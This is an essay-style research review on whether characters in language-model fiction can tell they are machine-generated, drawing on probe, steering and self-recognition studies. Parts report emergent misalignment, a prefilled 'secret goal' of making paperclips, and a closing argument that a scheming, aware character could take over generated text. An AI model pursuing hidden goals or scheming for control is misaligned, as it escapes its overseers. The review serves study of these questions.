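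Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, that post-trained models are more certain about the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Base models showed essentially no such difference. This is some evidence against the idea that characters in base-model fiction infer that they are generated. However, the study compared text from different models, and a base model might still distinguish machine text from human text.

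They also asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to report whether someone had inserted the opening of its answer. For example, the prompt might say "Think of a food", and the answer might begin with a prefilled "Haggis is". The model could often detect the insertion. They then replaced the network's stored record of the question with its record of a prompt that did ask about haggis, and the model stopped reporting a prefill, although its answer had not changed. In four of five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1 percent.

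The model seems to have compared the answer with what the question had led it to expect. Applying only the part of the replacement that involved the network's internal measures of surprise and certainty did not change the report. The model's greater certainty about its own text and its explicit report about the prefill relied on different mechanisms.

A probe might therefore show that the network represents the text as machine-generated when the Victorian lady says "someone is writing us", even if her line comes from the genre. Steering is a more direct test. A researcher could push the network's state towards the machine side of the probe's boundary, without changing the words of the story, and see whether she says the line more often.

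## Whether the belief belongs to the character or to the model

A novelist knows that she invented her heroine, but the heroine usually doesn't. Fiction sampled from a language model allows the same split. The model may represent the text as generated, and a character may say "a machine is writing me", but either can occur without the other. Here, *represents* means only that the model's internal states carry that information, as Quaremba and colleagues' probes suggest they do in Llama 3 8B. Philosophers disagree about whether such a state counts as a belief, but for a character's claim to be generated, it matters more whether the line depends on the state.

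### Four combinations

Suppose Llama writes a story in which a Victorian lady pours tea and complains about the rain. The network's states may mark the text as machine-written from the first page, but the lady never mentions it, and in such a quiet scene she has no reason to. If the probe results carry over to fiction, most sampled stories are probably like this.

A character can also claim to have been created when the model does not represent the text as machine-generated. Suppose someone types out the opening of Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author*, and a model writes the Father's next speech. A person wrote everything before that speech, and the network's states may correctly mark it as human. The Father still insists that an author created him, because he has insisted on it since his entrance.

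Sometimes the belief belongs to both the character and the model. A heroine may complain that the innkeeper keeps introducing himself and say that a machine is writing her, while the same repetition shifts the network's internal states towards those associated with machine-written text. Her line is an inference only if that shift helped to produce it.

The character and the model can also both lack the belief that the text is generated. For example, a model might continue a typed page of *Adam Bede* while its internal states represent the text as human-written and Adam talks about carpentry.

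Counting characters' claims alone would group Pirandello's Father with the heroine at the inn, while using a probe alone would group the heroine with the lady pouring tea. Telling the three apart takes both measurements and a way to find out whether what one measures affects what the other measures. The closest experiments made both measurements, but on other kinds of claims, such as what Charles Darwin believed about light.

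### Playing Darwin without believing him

A model playing Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model in such a role also comes to represent the character's false beliefs as true.

They measured this with a *truth probe*, which works like Quaremba and colleagues' probes but was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements instead of human and machine text. The probe takes the network's state at the end of a new statement and scores it by which side of the boundary between true and false it falls on, and how far from that boundary it is. They rescaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1.

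Most of the work used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with the main tests repeated on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The fifteen personas were ten historical figures and five generic types from the past. For each one, Claude wrote 120 falsehoods that the persona would have believed, such as Darwin's "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. All the statements are false today, so if the believed ones score higher, the persona is the likely reason.

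The researchers induced the personas by describing the character in a prompt, filling the context with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, the most thorough method, which starts from a short written constitution for the character. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the constitution, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, mostly bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly in general.

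Two further tests looked at behaviour. In the first, the researchers prefilled the model's turn with one of the persona's false beliefs, then challenged it by asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the reply still affirmed the claim. In the second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
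|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe figure is for falsehoods about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, while the other two figures are for 390 false statements on a wider range of subjects.

Prompting alone produced a character that gave fitting answers to every question about who it was. But the character's false beliefs scored only slightly higher than matched falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. This gap appeared for all fifteen personas and was 0.86 for prompting and 0.93 for fine-tuning, on a different scale from the rises in the table. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a small selective shift that leaves the beliefs on the false side.

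The fine-tuned model wasn't simply backing down under pressure, because 64.9 percent of the time it stood by claims that both the persona and modern science accept. It also often withdrew a false belief while still speaking as the character, as when "Darwin" gave up the aether. Open Character Training had a weaker effect on Qwen, where the score rose by 0.09 and the model stood by 41.6 percent of the beliefs.

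The researchers acknowledge that truth probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Challenging the model on its claims gives some independent support for the probes, though the connection is loose. The model stood by about 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27 percent of those one standard deviation above.

If a character's claim to be generated behaves like Darwin's aether, a network can write it fluently without representing it as true, and a sceptical listener could talk the character out of it. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test any such claim, and there are reasons to expect a different result. The aether contradicts what the model learned about physics, whereas "a machine is writing this" is true and fits what a recent model has learned about itself. A high probe score might therefore reflect knowledge that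 played no part in producing the character's line. The probe was also trained on general facts, which stay true from one page to the next, whereas the truth of "a person wrote this paragraph" can change between paragraphs. The models they tested were also post-trained, whereas the lady with the phone came from a base model.

### When the probe's reading flips

Other conversations change a truth probe's readings much more. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a similar probe to Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (felt experiences, like the look of red), the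 readings flipped, so the answer first classified as factual ended up classified as not factual.

A transcript from another model had much the same effect on Gemma as a conversation it had written itself. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the reading swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the model playing a role, because a lasting change of mind would not reverse with every turn.

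Stories changed the readings far less than conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved them, and one about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious moved them only somewhat more. A heroine who says in a story that she is generated may therefore barely change what the network represents as true, while a chatbot that says so in its own turn may change it more.

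Lampinen and colleagues also asked Gemma questions like "Are you a large language model?", which come closer to a claim of being generated. It got 90 percent right with an empty context, 87 percent after the consciousness conversation, and 63 percent after a conversation about chakras in which the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. Playing a part can evidently make a chatbot less accurate even about whether it is a language model.

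The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Lampinen and colleagues read the network's state at the model's own "Yes" or "No", whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a statement in the user's turn. But Sturgeon's group reports that moving the statement to the model's turn made no significant difference. The topic of the statement may matter more. Gemma's training probably taught it a good deal about why the aether does not exist, but mainly a stock answer about its own qualia, and the stock answer should be easier to change. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and they did not show that the states they read caused any answers.

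Their results also raise a problem for a probe that detects machine writing. If a direction that means "true" at the start of a conversation can mean something else ten turns later, a direction that separates human from machine articles may not keep its meaning in the middle of a ghost story. A researcher would have to test the direction on ghost stories by people and by models before using it to draw conclusions about the ghost.

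### The assistant and John F. Kennedy

Darwin is clearly a character the model plays. It is less clear whether the model is also playing a character when it answers as the helpful assistant, without being asked for one. If the assistant is the model itself, then "I am generated" is the model's own statement, but if the assistant is another character, that statement is as open to question as the Victorian lady's.

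*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, quotes a Twitter debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". The difference is roughly that between an actor playing a surgeon and an actual surgeon. Chalmers's seminar abstract for *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". The prefix leaves open whether they have real mental states. He locates these agents in the memory thread of a particular conversation rather than in the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a chatbot's statement that it is generated can express a quasi-belief of the agent in that conversation, and we need not attribute it to another speaker.

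Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replied with a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born, and the model, writing Kennedy's turn, answers 1917. The network produces that line just as it produces the assistant's lines, yet it seems odd to say that it realises Kennedy. One could say that it realises its own conception of Kennedy, but to Lindsey that sounds a lot like role-play.

He offered two possible grounds for treating the assistant differently. Post-training might set it apart from other characters, which is an empirical question, and Lindsey thinks much of the evidence is against it. Or the difference might be that Kennedy existed outside the model and the assistant never did, so the performance has no original to fall short of. But the Victorian lady has no original either. If that were enough for realisation, the model would realise her too, and her suspicion that a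 machine is writing her would count as a quasi-belief of her own. The case for treating the assistant differently therefore has to rest on what post-training does.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic in February, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the view that the assistant is a character. In pretraining, the network learns to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. They think it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant, as readers do with characters in a story, and riskier to attribute them to the network.

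Part of their evidence is that the network reuses what it learned about other characters. It has internal features for traits such as secrecy or sarcasm, which respond to people in ordinary text. When researchers strengthen these features, the assistant becomes more secretive or sarcastic. The base model also already has an "assistant axis" in its internal states, which marks how assistant-like a speaker is and seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

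The assistant borrows in the same way when it talks about itself. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers prefilled Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the start of a sentence about a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a common example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such goal. They think the network identified the assistant as an AI and supplied a goal that such a character might have. A chatbot's account of being generated could come from the same stock of AI characters, in which case it would be true by luck.

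They also distinguish a character's errors from the author's. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted her to be wrong, may not know the correct boiling point, or may be using the words for some other purpose, such as a coded message. The first two possibilities also apply to a character who denies that a machine is writing her. The network may represent the text as machine-written and keep her ignorant of this because the story calls for it, or it may have no such representation, and she would say the same thing in either case.

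Emergent misalignment is one of the persona selection model's main examples. Training an assistant to write insecure code makes it more like the sort of character who would do that, and such a character is malicious in other ways. Sturgeon and colleagues' numbers suggest that this kind of selection goes deeper than playing Darwin. The difference may be that a prompt asks the assistant to act as Darwin, while bad training changes the assistant itself. In discussing training prompts that ask for bad code, Marks and colleagues contrast praising a child for playing a bully in a school play with praising the child for bullying. Applying that comparison to the truth probe is a guess, but it would explain why the probe moves more when the default character changes than when the model plays a role.

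Marks and colleagues leave open whether characters account for everything an assistant does. In one picture they discuss, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. In another, the network has purposes that no character shares and plays the assistant to serve them. The silent Victorian lady would be a very different case under each. If the network has no aims, its representation of the text as machine-written affects events only by changing its predictions of what the characters will do. If it has aims of its own, it could act on that information even if no character knew it.

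### A self-model that the world contradicts

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the assistant and Kennedy are no longer symmetric once something outside the model can respond to them. The real Kennedy could telephone his wife or sign a cheque, but a simulated Kennedy's calls would not go through. He would also find that he understands nearly every programming language, which does not fit what is known of Kennedy. The assistant's picture of itself is imperfect, but it fits what happens to it, since it really meets users, files and programs that run its code.

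*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that developers can freely choose many of an assistant's traits but not all of them, because a strong enough learner will drop a self-description that keeps making bad predictions. Its example is a model trained to think that it is Kennedy and then put through a long course of coding tasks. The essay predicts that it would be hard to end up with a system that still took itself for a president in the 1960s, but it reports no experiment.

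Comparing representations inside the network may not settle the question. Someone who came to believe he was Jesus would probably go on using the same brain representations for rooms and other people, and the difference might be small and in an unexpected place. The essay therefore treats the failure to find a clear internal difference between Claude and Kennedy as weak evidence that there is none. It expects the difference to show up instead in how well each character can predict its own behaviour.

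The argument is persuasive for an assistant with tools. It is much weaker for a character in a story that a model writes alone, because the same model writes the world that is supposed to contradict her. When the podcast host rang his wife, the script made the number dead, but it could as easily have had her answer. A simulated Kennedy in a novel can sign as many cheques as the plot requires. The story can still contradict a character if the model fails to keep the world consistent, as when an inn moves from Bath to York between pages, but a better writer would leave her less of that evidence.

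A commenter on the essay objected to treating the model and the character as a single self. The commenter argued that a rational Kennedy character who received coding problems and a Python interpreter should conclude that something very odd was going on, while the network might represent exactly what was going on, including that it was writing Kennedy. The commenter added that it is unclear how much the character's beliefs and the network's differ in practice, since a model can be wrong about itself and may mistake itself for a different model.

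### Who wrote the pirate's summary

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, play 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each persona summarised 30 news articles in one sentence apiece. Asvin G. then showed the summaries to the same personas and to the plain assistant, and asked each whether it had written them.

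The plain assistant claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and human-written ones with a probability near zero. It gave 0.89 to the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's. No persona claimed another's summaries more strongly than the persona that wrote them did. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

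One network wrote all these summaries. When the assistant denied writing the pirate's work, it was right about the persona but wrong about the network, and when the pirate claimed the dragon's work, it was wrong about the persona but right about the network. The correct answer to "Did you write this?" therefore depends on whether "you" means the persona or the network, and the model's answers mostly followed the persona it was playing.

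They did not follow it entirely. For the more flamboyant personas, the best guide to an answer was how predictable the text was to the persona compared with the assistant. Asvin G. also tried each of the other personas as the standard of comparison. The assistant was among the three best standards for seven of the eight most distinctive personas, and no other persona did as well. For personas close to the assistant, such as the librarian, it ranked 15th or lower out of 23.

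He interprets this as weighing two hypotheses, that the persona wrote the text or that the assistant did. A pirate character would then be judging authorship partly against the model's default voice, so the judgement would not belong wholly to either the character or the model. The evidence is correlations in one model, and he did not trace the computation inside the network. If the interpretation is right, it applies only to post-trained models, because a base model has no default assistant to compare against. Asvin G. notes that earlier work found base models unable to recognise their own writing at all.

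Removing the persona is another way to find out what the model contributes. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped forty books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 consequential choices, they also had the model choose without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. The persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one in five choices, although interviews inside the stories showed that the characters still knew who they were.

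Zhang and colleagues measured how hard characters push and never asked them about being generated, but their method would work for that question too. A researcher could stop a story just before the lady says that a machine is writing her, remove everything that makes her a suspicious Victorian, and sample the line again. If an undescribed speaker in the same room made the same remark, the remark would be a habit of the model and would tell us little about her.

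### Turning down the role-play features

Another approach is to look for role-play inside the network and switch it off. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did this for claims of consciousness. They first told chat models to focus on their own focusing, which led most of them to report experiences that they otherwise denied. In Llama 3.3 70B, they then adjusted features associated with deception and role-play, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's state into many separate parts. One feature concerned keeping up a role by concealing that the speaker is artificial.

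When they suppressed a random handful of these features, the model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials, compared with 16 percent when they amplified them. The model also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, under suppression (0.44) than under amplification (0.20). After three control prompts that did not ask the model to attend to itself, neither adjustment produced any claims of experience.

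Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, strengthening role-play should have made them more common, but it did not. Taken at face value, this result suggests that the model is role-playing when it denies them. Šekrst's objection that these features are not the states the reports describe also applies here. The finding that a direction in the network can change its meaning over a conversation is relevant too, since the prompt that produced the claims was an unusual conversation.

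Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may imitate people describing their experience without representing this as imitation, in which case no role-play feature would be involved. These features respond when the network represents a speaker as pretending. A model continuing a memoir would represent the speaker as a person remembering her childhood, so the features would not respond.

The same difficulty is greater with the Victorian lady, because she isn't pretending either. She sincerely wonders whether someone is writing her, and a model can learn to produce sincere wondering from *Niebla* as easily as from a diary. Suppressing the role-play features could leave her line just as common, even if it came entirely from the genre. If suppression instead made an assistant more likely to admit that it was generated, the most likely reason would be that it had stopped following an instruction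 to hide this.

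## Signs of machine sampling that a character could notice in its own text

A character can infer from its own text that a machine is writing it only if the preceding text contains something that machines write more often than people do. In a Victorian story, such signs may include a mobile phone or an inn that is in Bath in one scene and York in the next. But under ideal conditions, a predictor's own text gives it no evidence on average about where the text comes from, however long the story is.

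### When sampled text gives nothing away

Take a predictor that weighs kinds of document by Bayes' theorem, and write w(θ) for the current weight of kind θ. Its probability for the next token x is the weighted average

P(x) = Σθ w(θ) × P(x | θ).

Once the token x is on the page, the new weight of θ is w(θ) × P(x | θ) / P(x). At temperature 1, the program draws each token x with probability P(x). The average new weight, over all the tokens it might draw, is therefore

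Σx P(x) × w(θ) × P(x | θ) / P(x) = w(θ) × Σx P(x | θ) = w(θ).

P(x) cancels, and the probabilities under any one kind of document add up to one, so the average weight after the draw equals the weight before it. The same argument applies to every later token.

Suppose machine-sampled text has a weight of 5 percent, and that a phone comes next 2 percent of the time in machine-sampled text and 0.1 percent of the time in other text. A phone then appears in about one story in 513, where the weight of machine-sampled text rises to 51 percent. In the other 512 it falls to 4.91 percent, so the average across all the stories is still 5 percent.

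A single story can therefore mislead the predictor in either direction, but the constant average limits how often this happens. If the weight starts at 1 in 1,000, it can ever reach 50 percent in at most one story in 500, because otherwise the average would rise. If the predictor has also learned its training text perfectly, its characters will suspect a machine exactly as often as characters in that text do after the same opening.

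The hypothesis that this same predictor is generating the text at temperature 1 never gains or loses weight, whatever tokens appear, because it gives each token the same probability P(x) as the predictor does.

Real models depart from this ideal. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a related condition, the *martingale property*, for data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients' results in a drug trial. If a model sees the results for fifty patients and then invents results for fifty more, its forecast should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. In three artificial experiments, with models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, the property held over short runs of invented data, but in some settings the forecasts drifted over longer runs. Falck, Wang and Holmes call this "introspective hallucination". If stories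 behave the same way, a model's estimate of who is writing could drift simply because the story goes on, although the theory doesn't predict the direction.

### Temperature and truncation

The proof assumes that the program draws tokens with the predictor's own probabilities. People who generate text often lower the temperature, which leaves signs in the text.

Suppose the predictor gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, giving about 0.988 and 0.012. The rarer word then turns up once in 82 such choices instead of once in ten.

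Each choice is evidence about which of the two settings produced it. When the likely word appears, the log of the odds shifts by ln(0.988/0.9), or about 0.093, towards the colder setting. When the rare word appears, it shifts by about 2.104 the other way. Averaged over what the colder program actually draws, the gain is

0.9878 × 0.0931 − 0.0122 × 2.104 ≈ 0.066 nats per token.

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A hundred such tokens yield about 6.6 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 760. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 43 percent.

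Any given hundred tokens may provide much more or much less evidence. If the rare word never appears, the odds go up by a factor of about 11,000, and each appearance divides that by nine. A real story would also need more than a hundred tokens, because many of its tokens are nearly certain at any temperature and so carry almost no evidence. Real predictors also underuse the evidence they get. Imran and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B moved, on average, only 46 percent as far as Bayes' theorem requires. A predictor that did the same here would end up at about 2 percent instead of 43 percent.

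Consistently predictable wording is also ambiguous evidence of machine sampling. A timid human author who always picks the obvious word produces a similar pattern, so a predictor may become more confident that an unoriginal human wrote the text, not a machine.

A separate program can estimate a finished text's temperature. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, has a model score every token in a text, then finds the temperature at which the tokens' total score matches the total expected from that model. When a model was used on its own 200-token texts, the estimate was usually close to the true setting. The method failed near zero, where different settings yield identical text, and at high temperatures, for reasons he could not explain. With Qwen3 14B, the estimates for human writing averaged 1.01 for poems, 1.02 for film reviews, 1.10 for jokes and 0.92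 for Python code. These averages are close to 1, as expected if the model has learned human text well, so a story sampled at 0.5 ought to stand out. But the program had access to every score, and its estimates don't show that a network makes similar ones as it writes.

Another common practice is to exclude unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and *nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent. Suppose human writers choose a token outside that set one time in twenty. Then a hundred tokens in a row from inside it multiply the odds that the text was sampled this way by about 170, and a single token from outside rules out such sampling.

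In the earlier example of the lady who opens her bag in 1880, "letter" and "fan" together have 99 percent of the probability, so nucleus sampling at 95 percent would never produce "phone". A cautious setting therefore removes the mistakes that a character could talk about, though it leaves a strong statistical trace.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that top-k text was more probable than human writing and that untruncated samples were significantly less probable. Even sampling at temperature 1 therefore left a detectable sign in text from the models of the time. People and programs detect different signs. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) reports that trained human raters classified the longest excerpts correctly only 71.4 percent of the time. A classifier trained on top-k samples scored 90.1 percent on other top-k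 samples but 43.8 percent on untruncated ones. A predictor that had learned what one sampler's text looks like might likewise fail to recognise another's. Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025) partly avoid this problem in *TempTest* by looking for the distortion that temperature and top-k sampling leave behind, which requires no knowledge of the model that wrote the text.

### Loops, contradictions and the lighthouse keeper

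At extreme sampling temperatures, anybody can see that something is wrong with the text. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2 and Pythia that found repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. A character might hear the same sentence over and over at a low temperature, or hear the people around her talk nonsense at a high one.

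Between these extremes, the most visible signs are contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an automated checker to find them in long stories by a range of models. Most concerned facts or the order of events. They tended to fall around the middle of a story, in passages where the model's probabilities were more spread out. The phone fits this pattern, since a model is more likely to draw an unlikely word when no word is very likely.

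Human authors contradict themselves too, and the difference is smaller than one might expect. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), models summarised or modernised human short stories, and a detector checked both versions for continuity errors. It flagged 31 percent of the originals and 45 percent of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model. A flagged error therefore multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by about 1.5, as much as five or six tokens do in the temperature example. The true ratio may be higher, because some of the flags on human stories were probably false alarms. When the models moved stories to the present day, they sometimes kept plot elements that were no longer believable there, the reverse of putting a phone in a Victorian story.

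Stock names can be far stronger evidence. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined nearly 20,000 stories by language models. A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent of them, a character called Elias in 27 percent and one called Elara in 13 percent. Claude titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Elara" occurred 1,221 times per million words, compared with about once per million in fiction from the web and hardly ever in a sample of English literature. For a reader who knows these figures, one "Elara" multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by roughly 1,000, a larger factor than a hundred cold tokens would give.

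Some names point to a particular family of models. Claude tends to pair an Elena with a Marcus, according to *The Ghost Couple* (2026), while GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, appears with a different partner each time.

This evidence may not last. *The Ghost Couple* cites a count of more than 62 books on Amazon that feature Elara Voss, a name with no known use before language models. A predictor that trains on those books, which are credited to human authors, could learn that Elara is a typical heroine's name in self-published fiction, and the name would then indicate a genre rather than machine sampling. Developers can also remove the sign. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that changing how 20 models sampled names, without retraining them, eliminated 89 percent of the excess concentration.

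### What the network registers

A sign on the page matters only if the network responds to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey's study, which supplied the earlier evidence that base models do not single out their own text, is the most detailed attempt to measure such a response. They used *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p × ln p,

summed over all tokens. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the choice between 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33.

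Asvin G. and Lindsey first had five post-trained models chat with a small model that played the user. Each of the five was much more certain about the next token in the assistant's turns than in the user's. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy on its own replies was 0.02 nats, about the entropy when one token has a 99.7 percent probability. On ordinary web pages it was 1.74 nats, about the same as a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens.

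Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so the researchers then controlled for topic. Llama read answers to the same twenty questions, written by itself and by four other models, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and as plain text without chat markers. It was most certain about its own answers in all three positions, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. When five models read one another's answers in every combination, each was most certain about its own, so the result wasn't just due to Llama writing unusually predictable prose.

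The base version of Llama showed no such preference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the base model was reading answers by the post-trained version, which are not quite its own text. A test on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 avoids this problem, since each version read text it had generated itself. The base version again showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models'.

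In OLMo's later versions, the effect appeared in stages. After training on sample conversations, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only in the assistant's turn, and elsewhere it was less certain. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to all three positions, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then widened the gap. The first two stages use fixed examples, so a model apparently doesn't have to train on its own output to start treating it differently. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no effect, while at about 70 billion the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats.

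The effect also holds when the models play other characters. When all five models played a pirate, or a scientist, each was still most certain about its own text. In another test, only Llama wrote and read text as eight personas. Its entropy was lower when the reading persona matched the writing one, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The network is therefore slightly less certain about a pirate's speech than about the assistant's, even though it produced both.

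Part of the explanation seems to be *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced single tokens with likelier or less likely ones and fitted the change in entropy with a line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β,

where S is the surprise of the new token and H the entropy before it. On average, tokens drawn at temperature 1 are exactly as surprising as the entropy predicts, so the first term averages out to zero. The slope a was similar in all conditions. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for web text, but strongly negative in chat format, where the model became more certain even after a token that was no less surprising than expected. Pushing the network's internal state towards higher surprise raised its entropy. Pushing it along the direction that tracks entropy itself had almost no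 effect, although a probe can read that direction easily.

When the base version of Llama continued web pages at temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly flat as the text went on. It fell at lower temperatures and rose at high ones. So even a network that doesn't single out its own writing responds to the sampling temperature. It responds to low-temperature text by predicting more of the same, which could help push a story into a loop and need not involve any hypothesis that a machine is writing.

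*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* found that the chat model could reliably tell its own output from human text, but the base model could not. The researchers think the chat model was drawing on experience with its own output during post-training. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model alter part of another's story, then asked the model that wrote the story to find the alteration. Over 36,000 stories, six leading models consistently beat chance, though by margins that varied widely between pairs of models.

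In these measurements, recognition was thus weakest in base models, whose claims of being generated would be the strongest evidence of real inference. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked simple questions, such as what causes thunder, and did most of their detailed work on a single model well behind the best available. They do not know how a network determines that a text is its own. A base model continuing a ghost story might still detect machine writing in general, as Quaremba and colleagues' probes suggest, without preferring its own.

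### What a character can mention

A character can notice repetition, such as an innkeeper who introduces himself three times, because she can hear it. She can't notice that a program sampled her scene at a low temperature. The sampling leaves a trace in the text, and the network may become more certain in response, but she has no access to word probabilities, and nothing happens in the scene that she could remark on. A name like Elara, for a heroine in a lighthouse, is an intermediate case. It is suspicious only to somebody who has read thousands of other stories, and most heroines haven't.

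Chat models are bad at reporting their own sampling temperature. Comșa and Shanahan found that Google's Gemini, when asked to estimate its temperature, usually denied having one. Telling it that it was a language model with such a setting helped only sometimes. It did better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from that. At a high setting it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly concluded that its temperature was high. But in Song and colleagues' larger test, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's. These chat models could not reliably report the setting, even though it leaves a measurable trace and a base network's certainty shifts with it.

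A model's report that someone has prefilled its answer has a better basis. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50 percent chance of this and asked it to look for signs, such as an abrupt change of style. By altering the network's stored record of the question, they could make a correct report vanish or produce a false one. For example, after Llama had freely chosen a food, they replaced the record with that of a question about haggis, and Llama could then report a prefill that had never happened. They could produce false reports in all eight topics they tried. The alteration worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama gave its verdict. The network apparently compares the answer with its record of the question when it needs to report, and does not keep track of who wrote what as the text goes along.

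Llama did not mention any such comparison when it gave its reasons. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill in an answer about the colour blue, saying that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. Llama may therefore have based its verdict on real evidence but made up the explanation to fit it. The heroine's speech about the inn could also be a made-up explanation.

When GPT-3 comments on a loop of repeated text, the evidence of machine sampling is plain, but it is unclear who is speaking. The comment can read like a caption, as in an example Astral Codex Ten reports: "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model." If GPT-3 learned to write such captions from web pages about GPT-2, it would caption a loop typed by a person just as readily, and the caption would not mean that a character had noticed anything.

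### Whether noticing gives a character influence

In a 2023 post, *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, the AI safety researcher Mikhail Samin argues that characters who notice such signs could come to dominate the text. He asks the reader to imagine standing in one of many worlds that a model is considering. A microphone in the room will pick up one spoken word, chosen partly by loudness, and the model will then consider a new set of worlds that fit that word. Someone who understood this would speak up and choose words that made people like her more likely in the next set. She might shout that she sees a hat appearing that makes its wearer more intelligent, and later text would tend to include the hat.

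Samin accepts that an ideal predictor, sampled at its own probabilities, would not behave like this. Suppose a scheming character has a weight of 1 percent and shouts a word that only she would say. The program draws that word one time in a hundred, and she takes over the story. The other ninety-nine times it draws something else, and her weight falls to zero. The proof shows that her expected weight stays at 1 percent whatever she says.

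Samin's argument therefore depends on the errors real models make. A network uses rules of thumb that work well for predicting one token of human text. When it reads its own output, small biases can accumulate, and training never corrects them because a base model doesn't generate text while it trains. If some of these errors favour characters who are slightly more aware and purposeful, each step gives such characters a little more weight, until a single capable agent controls the text. He presents this as an intuition and says he isn't confident in it.

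One commenter found the process plausible but mostly irrelevant, since people will deliberately instruct models to act as agents long before anyone discovers one by accident this way. Another argued that a model with fixed weights can learn only what fits in its context, so a character would keep making the same basic errors. Samin replied that contexts may get much longer, or that the process may settle on prompts short enough to fit. He also worried that a model may be unable to write characters much cleverer than people, or that such text may be so unlike human writing that the process breaks down.

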